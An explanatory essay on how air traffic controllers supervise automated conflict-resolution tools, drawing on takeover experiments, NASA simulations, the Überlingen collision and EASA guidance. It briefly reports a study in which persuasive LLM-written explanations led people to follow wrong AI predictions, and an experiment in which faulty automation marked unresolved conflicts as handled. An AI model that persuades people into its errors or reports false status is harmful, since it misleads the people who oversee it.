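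The controllers who watched Hawk and Falcon judged them by working out for themselves which aircraft mattered and what a good plan would be. Doing this for every flight would leave a supervisor with most of the work the agent was meant to take over, but a supervisor who didn't do it would have less to compare the agent's plans with and might gradually lose the skill to judge them. Procter and Rouncefield suggest that controllers keep some hands-on work, partly because those in the UK must already control traffic for at least 14 hours a month to stay qualified.

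Aerospace America reported plans for the project's next milestone, a 2026 experiment in which an agent receives live data about real aircraft. Keane and colleagues call this a shadow trial, which normally means that the agent's clearances do not reach the pilots. The experiment would test the agent on real traffic, but it would not settle how much a supervisor needs to see, because no controller would have to stop one of the agent's plans halfway through.

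## When the tool acts alone and fails

At level 3 of the SESAR scale, the controller no longer approves clearances but may have to stop the tool or take over. Suppose that in the conflict between A and B, the tool controls B and has just told its crew to turn left. A monitoring controller needs to know:

- what the tool has done: it has turned B left by 20 degrees, and the crew has acknowledged;
- what it will do next: return B to its route once B has passed behind A;
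- which aircraft it controls: B but not A;
- whether it is within its limits: its wind and radar data are current, and it can handle this kind of conflict;
- how long remains to take over: if B does not turn, 7 minutes 23 seconds until the two lose separation.

None of these items explains the turn. Controllers always noticed the fault and took over in the TAPAS malfunction runs, but experiments that measured people's responses to failures produced less reassuring results.

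### What happens when an aid misses something

Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested experienced controllers in simulated Free Flight, a concept in which pilots share responsibility for separation. The controllers worked with and without an aid for handling conflicts between aircraft. In the first experiment, the aid was reliable, and it improved their performance and reduced their mental workload. In the second, it was inaccurate, and controllers detected one particular conflict better without it.

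This single conflict shows that a tool can help experienced controllers in general and still make them worse at finding the conflict it gets wrong, but it cannot show how often that happens.

In a second paper from the same year, *Integrated Automation Enhances Air Traffic Controller Conflict Detection Performance Under Free Flight*, Parasuraman and Metzger (2005) expected two changes to help. Alerts that used more than one sense would draw controllers' attention back to the radar when text messages to pilots had distracted them. A display with more information about the predicted conflict would reduce the need to search for it. The title reports better detection. However, an alert can only point to a conflict the aid has found, so neither change would obviously help with one it has missed.

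The best-known summary of such research is a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, which combined 18 experiments from aviation and other fields. Within each experiment, they ranked the conditions by how much the automation did and compared this with a ranking of the results. They scored each comparison on a scale from −1, when the two rankings are exactly opposite, to 1, when they match.

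Routine performance improved with more automation (0.51), but performance after a complete breakdown got worse (−0.34). Workload (−0.24) and situation awareness (−0.29) also tended to fall, though results for both were inconsistent across experiments.

The trade-off was much steeper in six experiments that compared tools that only analyse information with tools that also choose an action. The score for performance after a breakdown was −0.90, but only two of the six experiments seem to have measured this, so the score is a weak basis for a design rule. A tool that only warns of the conflict between A and B belongs to the first, safer group, while one that proposes turning B belongs to the second, even if the controller still has to approve the turn. If the difference between the groups matters as much as this score suggests, the danger begins with partial automation.

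Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students as participants. Metzger and Parasuraman's study of controllers is one of the other four, but it scored zero in the meta-analysis for both routine performance and performance after a failure, so the general pattern does not come from that study. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that anyone can use such experiments to predict performance in complex systems, whose behaviour they consider essentially unpredictable.

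Onnasch and colleagues also looked for evidence that clearer displays reduced the effect of a failure. They found none, but they had too little data to conclude that clearer displays do not help.

### NASA's simulations of automated separation

NASA's Ames Research Center tested full automation with controllers in three simulations between 2007 and 2010. *A Controller-in-the-Loop Simulation of Ground-Based Automated Separation Assurance* (Homola, Prevot and colleagues, 2010) describes the third and summarises the other two.

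The 2007 simulation compared manual, interactive and fully automated conflict resolution at one, two and three times the traffic levels of the time. Automation reduced workload and improved safety and efficiency, particularly in heavy traffic. In the 2008 simulation, run at two and three times normal traffic, the computer separated the aircraft while controllers handled pilot requests it had passed on, scripted abnormal events and conflicts close to a loss of separation. The computer resolved 98 per cent of the conflicts it could plan for in advance. Only 75 per cent of the conflicts close to a loss of separation were resolved, although controllers had a separate program for last-minute manoeuvres in some runs.

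The 2010 simulation used traffic levels of about 1.5 and 2 times normal. Six current front-line managers from US control centres and four recently retired controllers staffed the test positions. The computer checked for conflicts up to 12 minutes ahead, worked out a resolution for each one and normally sent it straight to the aircraft. It referred a conflict to the controller if the resolution needed a turn of more than 31 degrees or a level change of more than 2,200 feet. For example, it would send B a 20-degree turn automatically but refer a 3,000-foot descent to the controller, who could then find a solution or run the algorithm again.

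Fixed limits like these are easy to learn, and a controller who knows them can tell in advance which conflicts to expect. Those conflicts are also likely to be the awkward ones, since an ordinary crossing rarely needs a turn of more than 31 degrees.

When the computer detected a conflict late, with less than three minutes left before a loss of separation, it worked out an emergency heading for one or both aircraft and sent it once less than two minutes remained. The controller then had to guide the aircraft safely back to their routes from headings that the computer had chosen.

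The display gave the controllers most of what a supervisor needs. A list showed each conflict's time to loss of separation, the closest point of approach, whether the aircraft were climbing or descending, and the computer's progress on a resolution. If an aircraft strayed from its path, its symbol grew larger. Homola and colleagues mention no display of the reasons for a resolution.

The automation and the controllers together resolved over 99 per cent of the conflicts, but some losses of separation still occurred, which Homola and colleagues link to the complexity of particular sectors. Workload was manageable in most situations. The participants found the arrangement highly acceptable at the lower traffic level but less so at the higher one. They also thought they had kept a reasonable awareness of the traffic, though people who have lost track of an aircraft may not know it.

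One screen in the simulation showed nearly 50 aircraft, each as a small arrowhead with its altitude. The controller had to request any other information. With full labels, a controller would have spent most of the time moving the labels apart. A person could take over a few of these aircraft but could hardly go back to separating all of them by hand. No explanation would change that, so a sector with this much traffic needs another automatic system to fall back on or a way to reduce the traffic quickly.

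### Takeover experiments from 2025 and 2026

In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) measured how people respond when a tool misses a conflict. They trained 204 students on a simplified simulation in which a sector typically contained eight aircraft. For half of them, the tool highlighted all pairs of aircraft on converging paths at the same level, and the participant decided which were in conflict and intervened. For the other half, the tool resolved conflicts itself by climbing one aircraft 1,000 feet and logged the change. Both versions missed the same six of 30 conflicts.

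The two groups caught a similar share of the conflicts their tools missed, but the group whose tool resolved conflicts took 12.1 seconds longer to intervene. Aircraft A and B approach each other at about 658 knots, so they would come 2.2 NM closer in that time. The delay matters little when several minutes remain, but it could use up much of the margin in a late conflict.

The delay might be longer in a control room. These participants knew they had to look for failures, and the tool missed one conflict in five. A tool in daily use would fail far less often, so its supervisor would have less reason to keep checking. But experienced controllers recognise conflicts much faster than students with about an hour of training.

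Griffiths and colleagues also asked participants every three minutes about their workload, fatigue and trust in the tool. Participants were 1.75 times less likely to resolve a missed conflict for each point that their workload rose above their own average on a ten-point scale, and 1.40 times less likely for each point that their fatigue rose. They were more likely to resolve one when their trust had risen, but in an earlier experiment by the same group, rising trust made people slower. It would therefore be unwise to judge a controller's readiness to take over by how much they trust the tool.

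*Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer* (Borghini, Latrach and colleagues, 2026) describes a more worrying kind of failure. Twenty professional controllers worked for eight minutes with a high level of automation, eight with ordinary tools and eight with automation that malfunctioned. The tool resolved conflicts through small speed changes and marked the aircraft it was handling with a clock symbol. In the last phase, it still marked aircraft as managed but left the conflict unsolved.

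Performance did not differ significantly between the phases among the 17 controllers with usable data, but this is weak evidence that the controllers coped. The main performance score divided an expert's rating by the controller's own rating, and then by the time the controller took to answer a question on the screen. A controller who rated themselves low and answered quickly would therefore score well. The expert's ratings did not differ significantly either (p = 0.1), but they covered each phase as a whole. Neither measure shows whether a controller noticed that a particular conflict was still unresolved.

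The takeover was also easier because the faulty automation always followed eight minutes of work with ordinary tools. The controllers had just been separating this traffic themselves, so they already had a mental picture of it that someone who had been supervising automation for a long time might lack. The experiment is also older than its publication date suggests, since it received ethical approval in 2017.

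### Sharing a sector with the computer

Controllers might keep that picture if they still handled part of the traffic, as in the shared sector that de Rooij and colleagues plan for Maastricht. Dividing the flights creates mixed conflicts, in which the computer controls one aircraft and the controller the other.

If the computer controls aircraft A and the controller has aircraft B, the controller can solve a conflict between them by hand or give B to the computer and let it separate the pair. The computer can also propose a solution, which needs the controller's explicit consent if it involves B. Or the computer can steer A around B on its own, which saves the controller work but may be less efficient because only one aircraft can maneuver.

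The controller and the computer each need information about the other's planned action, because two turns that work separately can fail when combined. In one calculated example, if the computer turns aircraft A right by 5 degrees, it passes aircraft B at a distance of 6.9 NM. If the controller turns B left by 14 degrees instead, the distance is about 7 NM. If both turns happen at once, it is only 3.0 NM, almost as small as if nobody had acted. Each turn is meant to send one aircraft behind the other, so together they largely cancel out. Software should detect this and recalculate, but the controller still needs to see that A is about to turn before giving B a clearance.

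In an earlier simulation, de Rooij and colleagues let six controllers hand individual flights to the computer and take them back. The controllers accepted the arrangement but seemed to pay less attention to the flights they had handed over. The researchers suspect that these flights fade from the controller's mental picture, so a mixed conflict surprises the controller, who has to look up the delegated flight again before acting.

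They suggest that the computer could flag such conflicts early, as the coordinating controller already does for the executive controller by adding the pair of flights to an on-screen list, but they have not tested this. They plan an experiment on the surprise, in which computer-controlled flights will suddenly appear in traffic that the controller has already sorted out, to imitate flights of which the controller has no mental picture.

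### Whether full automation needs more explanation or less

A controller who approves nothing probably doesn't need an explanation of every decision. The NASA participants supervised hundreds of automatic decisions from a list of conflicts and their status, and could not have read a reason for each one. Most of the clearances would also have been correct, so reading the reasons would have helped little.

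The opposite argument is that controllers who have not worked the traffic need more explanation, because they lack the picture that would make a clearance obvious. De Rooij and colleagues cite an experiment in which the computer detected the conflicts and the controllers only resolved them. The controllers were less aware of the traffic and chose less efficient solutions. This was an extreme separation of tasks, because the radar screen hid all traffic until the computer found a conflict. The slower interventions in Griffiths and colleagues' experiment offer similar evidence from a more ordinary display.

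The evidence for the second argument shows that controllers need more information, but not necessarily more explanation of the tool's decisions. A controller who has lost track of aircraft B first needs to know where it is going, who controls it and how much time remains. The controller can usually find out later why the tool turned B ten minutes ago. So as automation increases, routine explanations of individual clearances probably become less useful, while information about the tool's current actions, planned actions and limits becomes more important.

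The controller needs reasons again when deciding how far a failure extends. Suppose aircraft B has not turned as expected. If its crew never received the message, the controller can deal with B and leave the other flights to the tool. If the tool is using an old wind forecast, every clearance it has recently sent may be wrong. B looks the same on the radar in both cases, so the controller needs to know the cause to decide whether to take over one aircraft or all of them.

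In a mixed conflict, the controller also needs reasons again when approving a clearance. If the computer proposes a clearance for one of the controller's own flights, de Rooij and colleagues consider it important that the controller can promptly understand why it proposed that clearance rather than another safe one.

This division between status and reasons is still an inference. The takeover experiments compared different kinds of automation, or working automation with faulty automation. A direct test would give controllers the same failure and vary only what the display had shown them beforehand.

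### Awareness, explanation on request and alarms

Continuous information, such as a brief highlight on each clearance the tool sends, can keep the controller's picture up to date. It works only while the controller is looking at it, and 50 aircraft can produce more highlights than anyone can take in. It can also give false reassurance, as the clock symbol did in Borghini and colleagues' malfunction phase. The display should therefore not rely only on the tool's status reports. At Maastricht, flight labels already warn the controller if an aircraft has selected the wrong level or is leaving its cleared route. A similar check on the tool's clearances would show that B had not turned, even if the tool listed the conflict as solved.

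An explanation on request suits a controller who already suspects a problem and has time to investigate. It could help the controller tell whether the problem came from a lost message or an old wind forecast. It does not help a controller who believes that all is well. A faulty tool may also give a faulty explanation.

An alert can reach a controller who is looking elsewhere. Maastricht has one alert for losses of separation predicted within six minutes and another for those predicted within two. Because the two-minute alert uses only radar data, it could still work if the conflict tool had failed or had wrongly marked a conflict as solved. The controller would learn which two aircraft were about to come too close, but not what had gone wrong or which other flights were affected.

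An alarm also cannot replace the controller's picture of the traffic. When controllers at Maastricht change shifts, the incoming controller takes up to two minutes to form a first picture and plan. The outgoing controller briefs them on the weather, closed airspace, flights that need attention and flights already turned to solve a conflict. A controller who takes over from a failed tool may get no briefing and may have a conflict to solve at once. The system could help by continually saving the same information somewhere that stays available if the tool fails.

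Another approach is to give the controller more to do before anything fails. *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation* describes a simulator designed to lower the level of automation when a controller's vigilance drops. The controller then has to resolve conflicts by hand, and the screen highlights any aircraft they have not looked at for the time it takes to fly 1.5 NM (12 seconds at 450 knots). This could help a bored controller, but Griffiths and colleagues' results suggest that extra work could make a tired or overloaded controller more likely to miss a conflict. The system would therefore have to distinguish boredom from fatigue and overload.

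Lost skill is harder to repair than lost awareness, because a good display can remind controllers of the situation but cannot restore the practised judgement they need to solve several conflicts quickly. In related laboratory work, people who were better at detecting conflicts by hand also intervened faster and more accurately when automation failed, although skill explained only part of the difference between them.

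The shared sector that de Rooij and colleagues propose would preserve some of this practice. They want to start by delegating basic flights, which need little monitoring or thought. Setting aside flights that needed no action, as proposed in the 1990s, saved little work because controllers hardly attended to them anyway. To save more, the computer would have to take some flights that do need clearances, including some of the routine conflicts from which controllers learn their standard solutions. Experienced controllers might maintain their skills by handling the difficult traffic that remained, but trainees might never get enough practice with the easy cases.

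None of these experiments could measure how skill fades. The NASA participants spent eight days in the simulation, Borghini and colleagues' controllers spent 24 minutes, and Griffiths and colleagues' students had only just learned the task. Until someone tests controllers who have spent months supervising automation, regular manual practice is a safer precaution than a better explanation. That practice would have to include suddenly taking over traffic the controller has not been working.

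## How lead time limits what can be read

The time left before two aircraft come too close limits how much a controller can read before acting. Some aviation tools work more than an hour ahead, and others only half a minute. Tools with less lead time give their users fewer facts and more often just tell them what to do.

### From two hours to 35 seconds

SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories) works furthest ahead. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) launched it in September 2026, starting with three airports around Washington. According to WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*, the $875 million system adjusts schedules to reduce congestion, based on all planned airline flights, the weather and the wind.

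SMART's users are traffic managers, whose work resembles that of the flow managers in TAPAS. In KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?*, Phillip Buckendorf, whose company Air Space Intelligence is building the software, says that controllers will still keep aircraft apart and that a person will decide whether to take each recommendation. The software draws on more than 200 data sources, so a manager who wonders why it recommends delaying a flight needs to know which few of them mattered, and with an hour to spare has time to find out.

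SMART's useful lead time is less certain. In AVweb's *FAA Turns to AI To Ease ATC Strain*, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy says that a small change of flight path could remove a conflict "an hour and a half, two hours before" it happens. Three companies were still competing for the work when he said this, so he was describing a goal, not the system the FAA launched. The figure also seems optimistic for individual pairs of aircraft. If the wind along the route is 10 knots off the forecast, an aircraft will be about 1 NM from its predicted position after seven minutes, but 15 NM after 90 minutes. That far ahead, a tool can predict that too many flights will reach the same area at once, but it can't reliably identify which two will come within 5 NM of each other.

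| Tool | Time available | What the user receives | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMART | Perhaps 90 minutes or more | Recommended changes to routes and schedules | Which pairs of aircraft controllers will have to separate |
| Conflict tool | Typically 20 to 30 minutes for the planning controller, 5 to 10 for the executive | The two aircraft, the time left, the closest distance and often a resolution | Often the reasons and the uncertainty |
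| Short-term conflict alert | About 2 minutes | The two aircraft | The cause and the solution |
| On-board collision avoidance | 48 seconds for a warning, 35 for an order | The other aircraft's position, then an order to climb or descend | The reasons, and what the other crew has to do |

Short-term conflict alerts resemble the two-minute alert at Maastricht. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the German air accident investigation bureau (BFU), describes the version at the Zurich centre. A visual alert appeared 120 seconds before two aircraft were due to come within 6.5 NM of each other, and at night a sound followed once they were that close.

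The last protection is the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) in the cockpit, which works independently of controllers and ground radar. It interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft and recalculates the time until their closest approach every second. Above 20,000 feet, it gives a spoken warning of "traffic" at 48 seconds and displays the other aircraft's position and whether it is higher or lower. At 35 seconds, it issues a spoken command to climb or descend and marks the required rate in green on an instrument. The systems on the two aircraft coordinate, so if one crew hears "climb", the other hears "descend". This command is officially called a resolution advisory, but the crew has almost no choice about following it, unlike controllers who receive advisories from a conflict tool.

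### What a minute of reading costs

An idealised calculation shows how quickly delay becomes expensive. Two aircraft at the same level fly straight towards each other, each at 480 knots, which is 8 NM a minute. Only one of them turns, and it takes up its new heading instantly. To miss the other by 5 NM, it has to turn by

2 · arcsin(5 / (2vt))

where v is 8 NM a minute and t is the number of minutes to the collision. The aircraft start 2vt apart. When one of them turns, the direction in which they approach each other swings by only half as much, so the formula doubles the angle. The lead time is about 19 seconds shorter than t, because at this closing speed the pair comes within 5 NM 19 seconds before they would collide.

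The controller also needs time to give the pilot the instruction. One call in the accident the BFU investigated took just under 8 seconds. Training guidance from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) gives pilots 5 seconds to start responding to a TCAS order. If a pilot responds to the controller as quickly, and the readback takes another 5 seconds, about 18 seconds pass between the controller's decision and the turn.

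| Time to collision | Turn needed at once | Turn needed after 18 seconds for radio and response | Turn needed if the controller also reads for a minute first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 7° | 8° | 10° |
| 4 minutes | 9° | 10° | 13° |
| 3 minutes | 12° | 13° | 21° |
| 2 minutes | 18° | 21° | 53° |
| 1 minute | 36° | 53° | Too late |

A minute of reading adds only 2 degrees to the turn when five minutes are left, but 32 degrees when two minutes are left. The problem is worse in practice because aircraft take time to turn. At 480 knots and a bank of 25 degrees, an aircraft turns about 1 degree a second. A turn of 53 degrees would take 50 seconds, and the collision would be only 42 seconds away. Changing height is quicker. At the 1,500 feet a minute that TCAS normally requires, two aircraft, one climbing and the other descending, would be 1,500 feet apart after 30 seconds.

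Most conflicts develop more slowly than a head-on one. In the crossing of aircraft A and B, a 20-degree left turn by B gives 11 NM of separation if B turns immediately, 9.3 NM if it turns a minute later, and 5.7 NM if it turns after three minutes. After four minutes, the turn gives only 3.9 NM, which is less than the required separation.

When a tool detects a conflict five or more minutes ahead, the time left before the conflict usually allows for a short explanation. The controller's attention is the tighter limit, because time spent on aircraft A and B is taken from every other flight in the sector. The controllers in TAPAS who complained of short lead times faced both limits.

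In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants made a choice, saw an AI suggestion and then chose again. The second choice took 1.9 times as long with the important features highlighted as with no explanation, 3.2 times as long with a bar chart and 4 times as long with a written explanation. Participants took about twice as long when the AI disagreed with their first choice, which is when an explanation matters most.

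Suppose a controller needs 5 seconds to take in a bare proposal and, on the same ratio, 20 seconds to take in one with a written reason. In the head-on example, the extra 15 seconds would add less than half a degree to the required turn with five minutes left, 4 degrees with two minutes left and 35 degrees with one minute left. The ratio comes from a different task, but an explanation that is harmless to read with five minutes left can be dangerous when only one minute remains.

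### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 from Moscow and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany. All 69 people on the Tupolev and both pilots of the Boeing died. The Zurich centre was responsible for both aircraft.

One controller was handling all of Zurich's airspace while his colleague rested, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. He worked at two adjacent screens with separate radio frequencies because a delayed Airbus was approaching Friedrichshafen. Technicians modifying the centre's systems that night had disabled the main telephone lines and, without his knowledge, the visual conflict alert. The backup telephone was faulty, and his seven attempts to call Friedrichshafen took up much of his attention. The BFU reconstructed what happened from the recordings.

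| Time to collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 min 21 s | The Tupolev crew first calls Zurich. The Boeing has just reached the same level, 36,000 feet. The two are about 64 NM apart on crossing tracks, and the controller does not notice the conflict. |
| 2 min 8 s | A conflict alert goes off at the neighbouring Karlsruhe centre. Its controllers try eleven times to phone Zurich but cannot get through. |
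| 1 min 43 s | The last moment at which an order for a normal descent would have preserved separation. |
| 50 s | TCAS warns both crews of traffic. |
| 43 s | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 feet because of crossing traffic. |
| 36 s | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. Both start to descend. |
| 33 s | The Tupolev's copilot points out the order to climb. The pilot in command replies that the controller is guiding them down. |
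| 32 s | An audible conflict alert sounds in Zurich. Nobody in the room notices it. |
| 29 s | The controller repeats his instruction. He then places the other aircraft ahead and to the right, but it is on the left. |
| 22 s | TCAS orders the Boeing to descend faster. |
| 13 s | The Boeing crew reports a TCAS descent. The controller does not hear it. |
| 8 s | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb faster. |
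| 0 s | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet. |

Five minutes before the collision, the controller could have prevented it with one routine instruction, but was looking elsewhere. The Karlsruhe controllers saw the conflict with two minutes left, but the aircraft were not under their control.

The controller's final information was also out of date. When he saw the Tupolev descending, he considered the problem solved and turned back to the Airbus. His radar refreshed every 12 seconds, so it could not show the Boeing's descent until eight seconds before the collision. TCAS sent nothing to the ground, so he could learn of its instructions only by radio. Both Boeing pilots reported their descent at the same time, which garbled the start of the message, and a call from the Airbus on the other frequency drowned out the rest.

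The Tupolev crew had a different problem. They knew another aircraft was near, because they had been discussing the Boeing on their TCAS display for more than a minute and a half before the first warning, but they then received two incompatible orders within seconds. They needed to know that TCAS had probably told the Boeing to descend. A crew can work this out calmly on the ground from the way TCAS coordinates the two aircraft, but this crew had 36 seconds, and the controller was giving them new information that was partly wrong.

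### Deciding beforehand which order counts

The rules at the time did not clearly establish which order the crew should follow. One ICAO document warned pilots not to manoeuvre against a TCAS order, but it was mainly a technical specification. ICAO's operating procedures let pilots use their best judgement. The Tupolev's flight manual treated visual lookout and correctly following the controller's instructions as the most important protection, with TCAS as an additional instrument.

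Three months after the accident, the BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow TCAS whatever the controller had told them, unless doing so would be too dangerous. ICAO's procedures now give TCAS that priority. The investigators argued that pilots at this stage have no better basis for a decision than TCAS, and that checking with the controller would use up the time needed to avoid a collision.

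When there is no time to weigh reasons, people have to settle beforehand whose instruction counts, including when one comes from an AI conflict tool at level 3. If the tool has just told B to turn left and the controller tells B to climb, the crew needs to know which instruction to follow without asking for an explanation. The tool also needs a rule for what to do once TCAS has intervened. Under procedures already in force in 2002, controllers were not to alter an aircraft's path after its pilot reported a TCAS manoeuvre, until the pilot reported returning to the clearance. A tool that sends its own clearances should have to follow the same rule, but it can't depend on hearing a radio call. The BFU recommended sending TCAS orders automatically to the ground, which would help a tool as much as a controller.

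Such a rule works only if everyone follows it. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, found in simulations that the first TCAS orders would have kept the two aircraft safely apart if both crews had followed them accurately. The Tupolev was also descending, so when the Boeing crew obeyed the second order, to descend faster, they reduced the height difference between the aircraft.

The Überlingen rule is also a poor model for the minutes before a TCAS order. TCAS takes priority because there is so little time and because it coordinates a simple escape for both crews. With seven minutes left, the controller may know about a storm or a pilot's request that is missing from the conflict tool's data, and has time to act on it.

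### Experiments with AI advice and a clock

Researchers have tested AI advice under time pressure mainly outside aviation. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, asked people recruited online to use logical rules to choose medicines for imaginary aliens. The AI recommended the best medicine 60 per cent of the time, a correct but inferior one 20 per cent and a wrong one 20 per cent. It gave a short, easily checked reason with each recommendation.

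In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes. Half of the groups saw on-screen timers that recommended 60 seconds for each puzzle but let people take longer. Some participants saw the advice with the puzzle, and others had to give their own answer first.

| Help from the AI | Accuracy without and with timers | Seconds per puzzle | Share of wrong or inferior advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
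| None | 0.66, then 0.51 | 86, then 44 | – |
| Advice shown first | 0.77, then 0.74 | 76, then 41 | 41%, then 59% |
| Advice after the person's own answer | 0.79, then 0.76 | 79, then 55 | 36%, then 44% |

Hurried people accepted much more poor advice when they saw the advice first (p = 0.008). But advice also helped people most when they were hurried, because their accuracy without it fell to 0.51. A controller under pressure may similarly perform better overall with a tool but become worse at noticing its mistakes.

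An earlier experiment by the same researchers, with 159 people who worked both with and without timers, found no significant rise in reliance on poor advice with timers (p = 0.13). Participants who had worked with a timer kept working quickly after it was removed. If controllers did the same, they could carry habits from busy periods into quiet ones, when they would have time to check the advice.

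*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found a smaller effect in a pathology task. The average weight that 28 participants gave to the AI's advice rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under time pressure (p = 0.017). This measure includes reliance on both good and bad advice, so the increase was not necessarily harmful.

The closest parallel to controllers comes from a study of children's emergency care. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave 35 medical professionals limited time to decide whether simulated injured patients needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. Participants worked without AI support, with a summary of the relevant patient information, and with the summary plus a recommendation. They decided correctly more often with the summary and recommendation than without support, although some recommendations were wrong. Their accuracy with the summary alone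 was neither significantly better than without support nor significantly worse than with the summary and recommendation. Neither kind of support slowed their decisions.

This result favours giving a hurried expert a proposal as well as the facts. Neither this study nor the one by Swaroop and colleagues tested a recommendation without an explanation, so neither shows how much, if anything, an explanation adds under time pressure.

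Mastrianni and colleagues also summarise two earlier experiments that suggest why timing matters. Extra time helped people who saw an AI prediction at the start to move away from wrong predictions, and it made people who had first formed their own answer more willing to accept the AI's advice. People in a hurry seem to stick with whichever answer they thought of or saw first. The experts in ARTIMATION usually formed their own solution first, so under time pressure they might dismiss a good proposal. A controller who has just taken over unfamiliar traffic has no solution yet and might accept the tool's proposal too readily.

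These experiments are probably better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. Swaroop and colleagues do not know whether their findings hold for experts under time pressure. Their puzzles were new to everyone, whereas an experienced controller can often recognise a conflict and its standard solution in seconds. But their participants had one puzzle at a time, and no lives depended on the answer. MUFASA provides more direct evidence that expertise does not remove the effect, because its controllers accepted more advisories in heavy traffic than in light traffic.

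### Moving the explanation to another time

Controllers can read some of the explanation before the shift. A TCAS order can be only a word or two long because it relies on what the pilot has already learned about the system. But a course is not enough. The four Tupolev crew members who discussed the Boeing had all had TCAS training within the previous two years, yet the pilots flying the aircraft followed the controller instead of the TCAS order. The BFU recommended practice in simulators or interactive computer training. Controllers would similarly need to practise cases in which a conflict tool's proposal differs from their own and they have only seconds to choose.

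An earlier warning gives controllers more time to read, but they would spend some of it on explanations of conflicts that never happen. The planning controller could do some of this reading. Twenty minutes before a predicted conflict, the planner could read why a tool proposes turning aircraft B, check the turn against the rest of the traffic and pass only the agreed turn to the executive controller. This would not help with conflicts that first appear late, such as those caused by a climbing aircraft.

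For late conflicts, a single default solution with more detail on request makes sense and matches what the TAPAS controllers preferred. The controller also needs to know whether there is time to request the detail, so the display could state how long the solution will remain valid. For B, the 20-degree left turn would keep the aircraft 5 NM apart if it began within 3 minutes 22 seconds. Subtracting 18 seconds for the radio and the pilot leaves 3 minutes 4 seconds, and a real tool should subtract a further margin for wind. The controller could see from "Turn B left 20°, valid for 3 minutes" that there is time to ask a question. If the solution is valid for only 15 seconds, the tool should probably hide the longer explanation.

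Controllers can also examine a tool's reasons after the event, which is too late for that conflict but can reveal a fault before the tool repeats it. They can do this only if the system has saved the reasons. The Überlingen investigators could reconstruct events in both cockpits almost second by second, but the Zurich centre had not recorded the output of the backup radar display that the controller was using. The BFU recommended equipment that could replay exactly what a controller saw on the screen. An AI tool should also save the data it used, the alternatives it evaluated and the version of the model, because a later version might produce a different reason for the same turn.

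### When there is no time to catch an error

A serious objection to showing controllers only a proposal when time is short is that they will find it hardest to catch a bad one when it is most dangerous. Suppose the tool proposes turning B left but has omitted a third aircraft from its calculation. A controller with five minutes left may look over the area and find that aircraft, but a controller with one minute left will probably accept the turn.

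*Raising the Stakes* (2025) offers some support for this concern. People who took longer over a diagnosis were more likely to keep their own correct answer when the AI was wrong, but less likely to switch to the AI's answer when it was right. In the higher-stakes group, the link between longer decisions and keeping a correct answer largely disappeared. Participants chose how long to take, so the study cannot show that more time caused better decisions.

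An explanation might not solve the problem even if the controller had time to read it. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations written by a language model made people follow an AI's predictions more often, but much of the increase came from following wrong predictions. They were better at telling good predictions from bad ones when they saw only the prediction. A fluent reason for turning B left could likewise draw the controller's attention away from the aircraft the tool had missed.

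When lead time is short, a warning about the proposal itself probably helps most. A separate program could check each proposal against all nearby traffic and mark the turn in red whenever another aircraft is in the way, which the controller could see at a glance. A personalised tool would also need this check.

TCAS already contains a check of this kind. If a crew does the opposite of what TCAS instructs, the system can reverse its instructions to both aircraft. The version in use in 2002 did so only under strict conditions, which the Überlingen encounter did not meet. Engineers had developed a modification before the accident. According to Eurocontrol's analysis, the modified version would have reversed the instructions in time, and the aircraft would have passed safely if the Boeing crew had followed its new instruction.

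Automatic checks would still miss some errors, such as a turn towards a storm that a pilot has just reported by radio. The best protection against these errors is to act while several solutions are still safe. A controller who turns B with seven minutes left can correct the turn if it was a mistake, but with one minute left there may be no time for a second instruction.

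## What European aviation guidance requires a tool to explain

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) recognises that the right explanation depends partly on time. It calls for information "with the appropriate level of detail and with appropriate timing", but does not specify what is appropriate for a conflict ten minutes away or two minutes away. The developer has to propose an answer when applying for approval, and the authority has to decide whether to accept it.

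The wording comes from *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, which EASA published in March 2024 as the second issue of a concept paper. This non-binding paper gives developers early notice of what EASA is likely to expect, and they can use it to prepare for approval until formal rules exist.

### Who has authority at each EASA level

EASA classifies AI systems by how much authority people give them. Its concept paper has three levels, and a paper EASA (2026) presented to Asian and Pacific aviation authorities lists a Level 0 below them.

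| EASA level | Who decides and acts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0, information automation | The software processes information that plays no direct part in a decision | A program sorts old traffic recordings |
| 1, assistance | The human decides and carries out every action | The tool proposes turning B left, and the controller gives the instruction by radio |
| 2, human-AI teaming | The tool can choose and carry out actions; the human oversees it and can override it at any time | The tool sends B the turn by data link while the controller watches |
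| 3, advanced automation | The tool has full authority; a human monitors it remotely or is not involved | The tool separates A and B with no controller at the screen |

EASA divides Level 1 into 1A, which augments what a person can do, and 1B, which helps a person make a decision or choose an action. A tool that only proposes a resolution therefore belongs to Level 1B. A tool that also transmits the proposal after the controller approves it belongs to Level 2, because at Level 1 the human carries out every action. The controller judges the same proposal in both cases, so this change of level alone should hardly affect how much explanation the controller needs.

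EASA's level numbers do not match those in the European ATM Master Plan. At level 3 in the TAPAS trials, the tool implemented its own clearances but the controller could still step in, so it counts as Level 2 under EASA's scheme. Guidance limited to EASA's Levels 1 and 2 therefore covers all the levels of automation that TAPAS tested.

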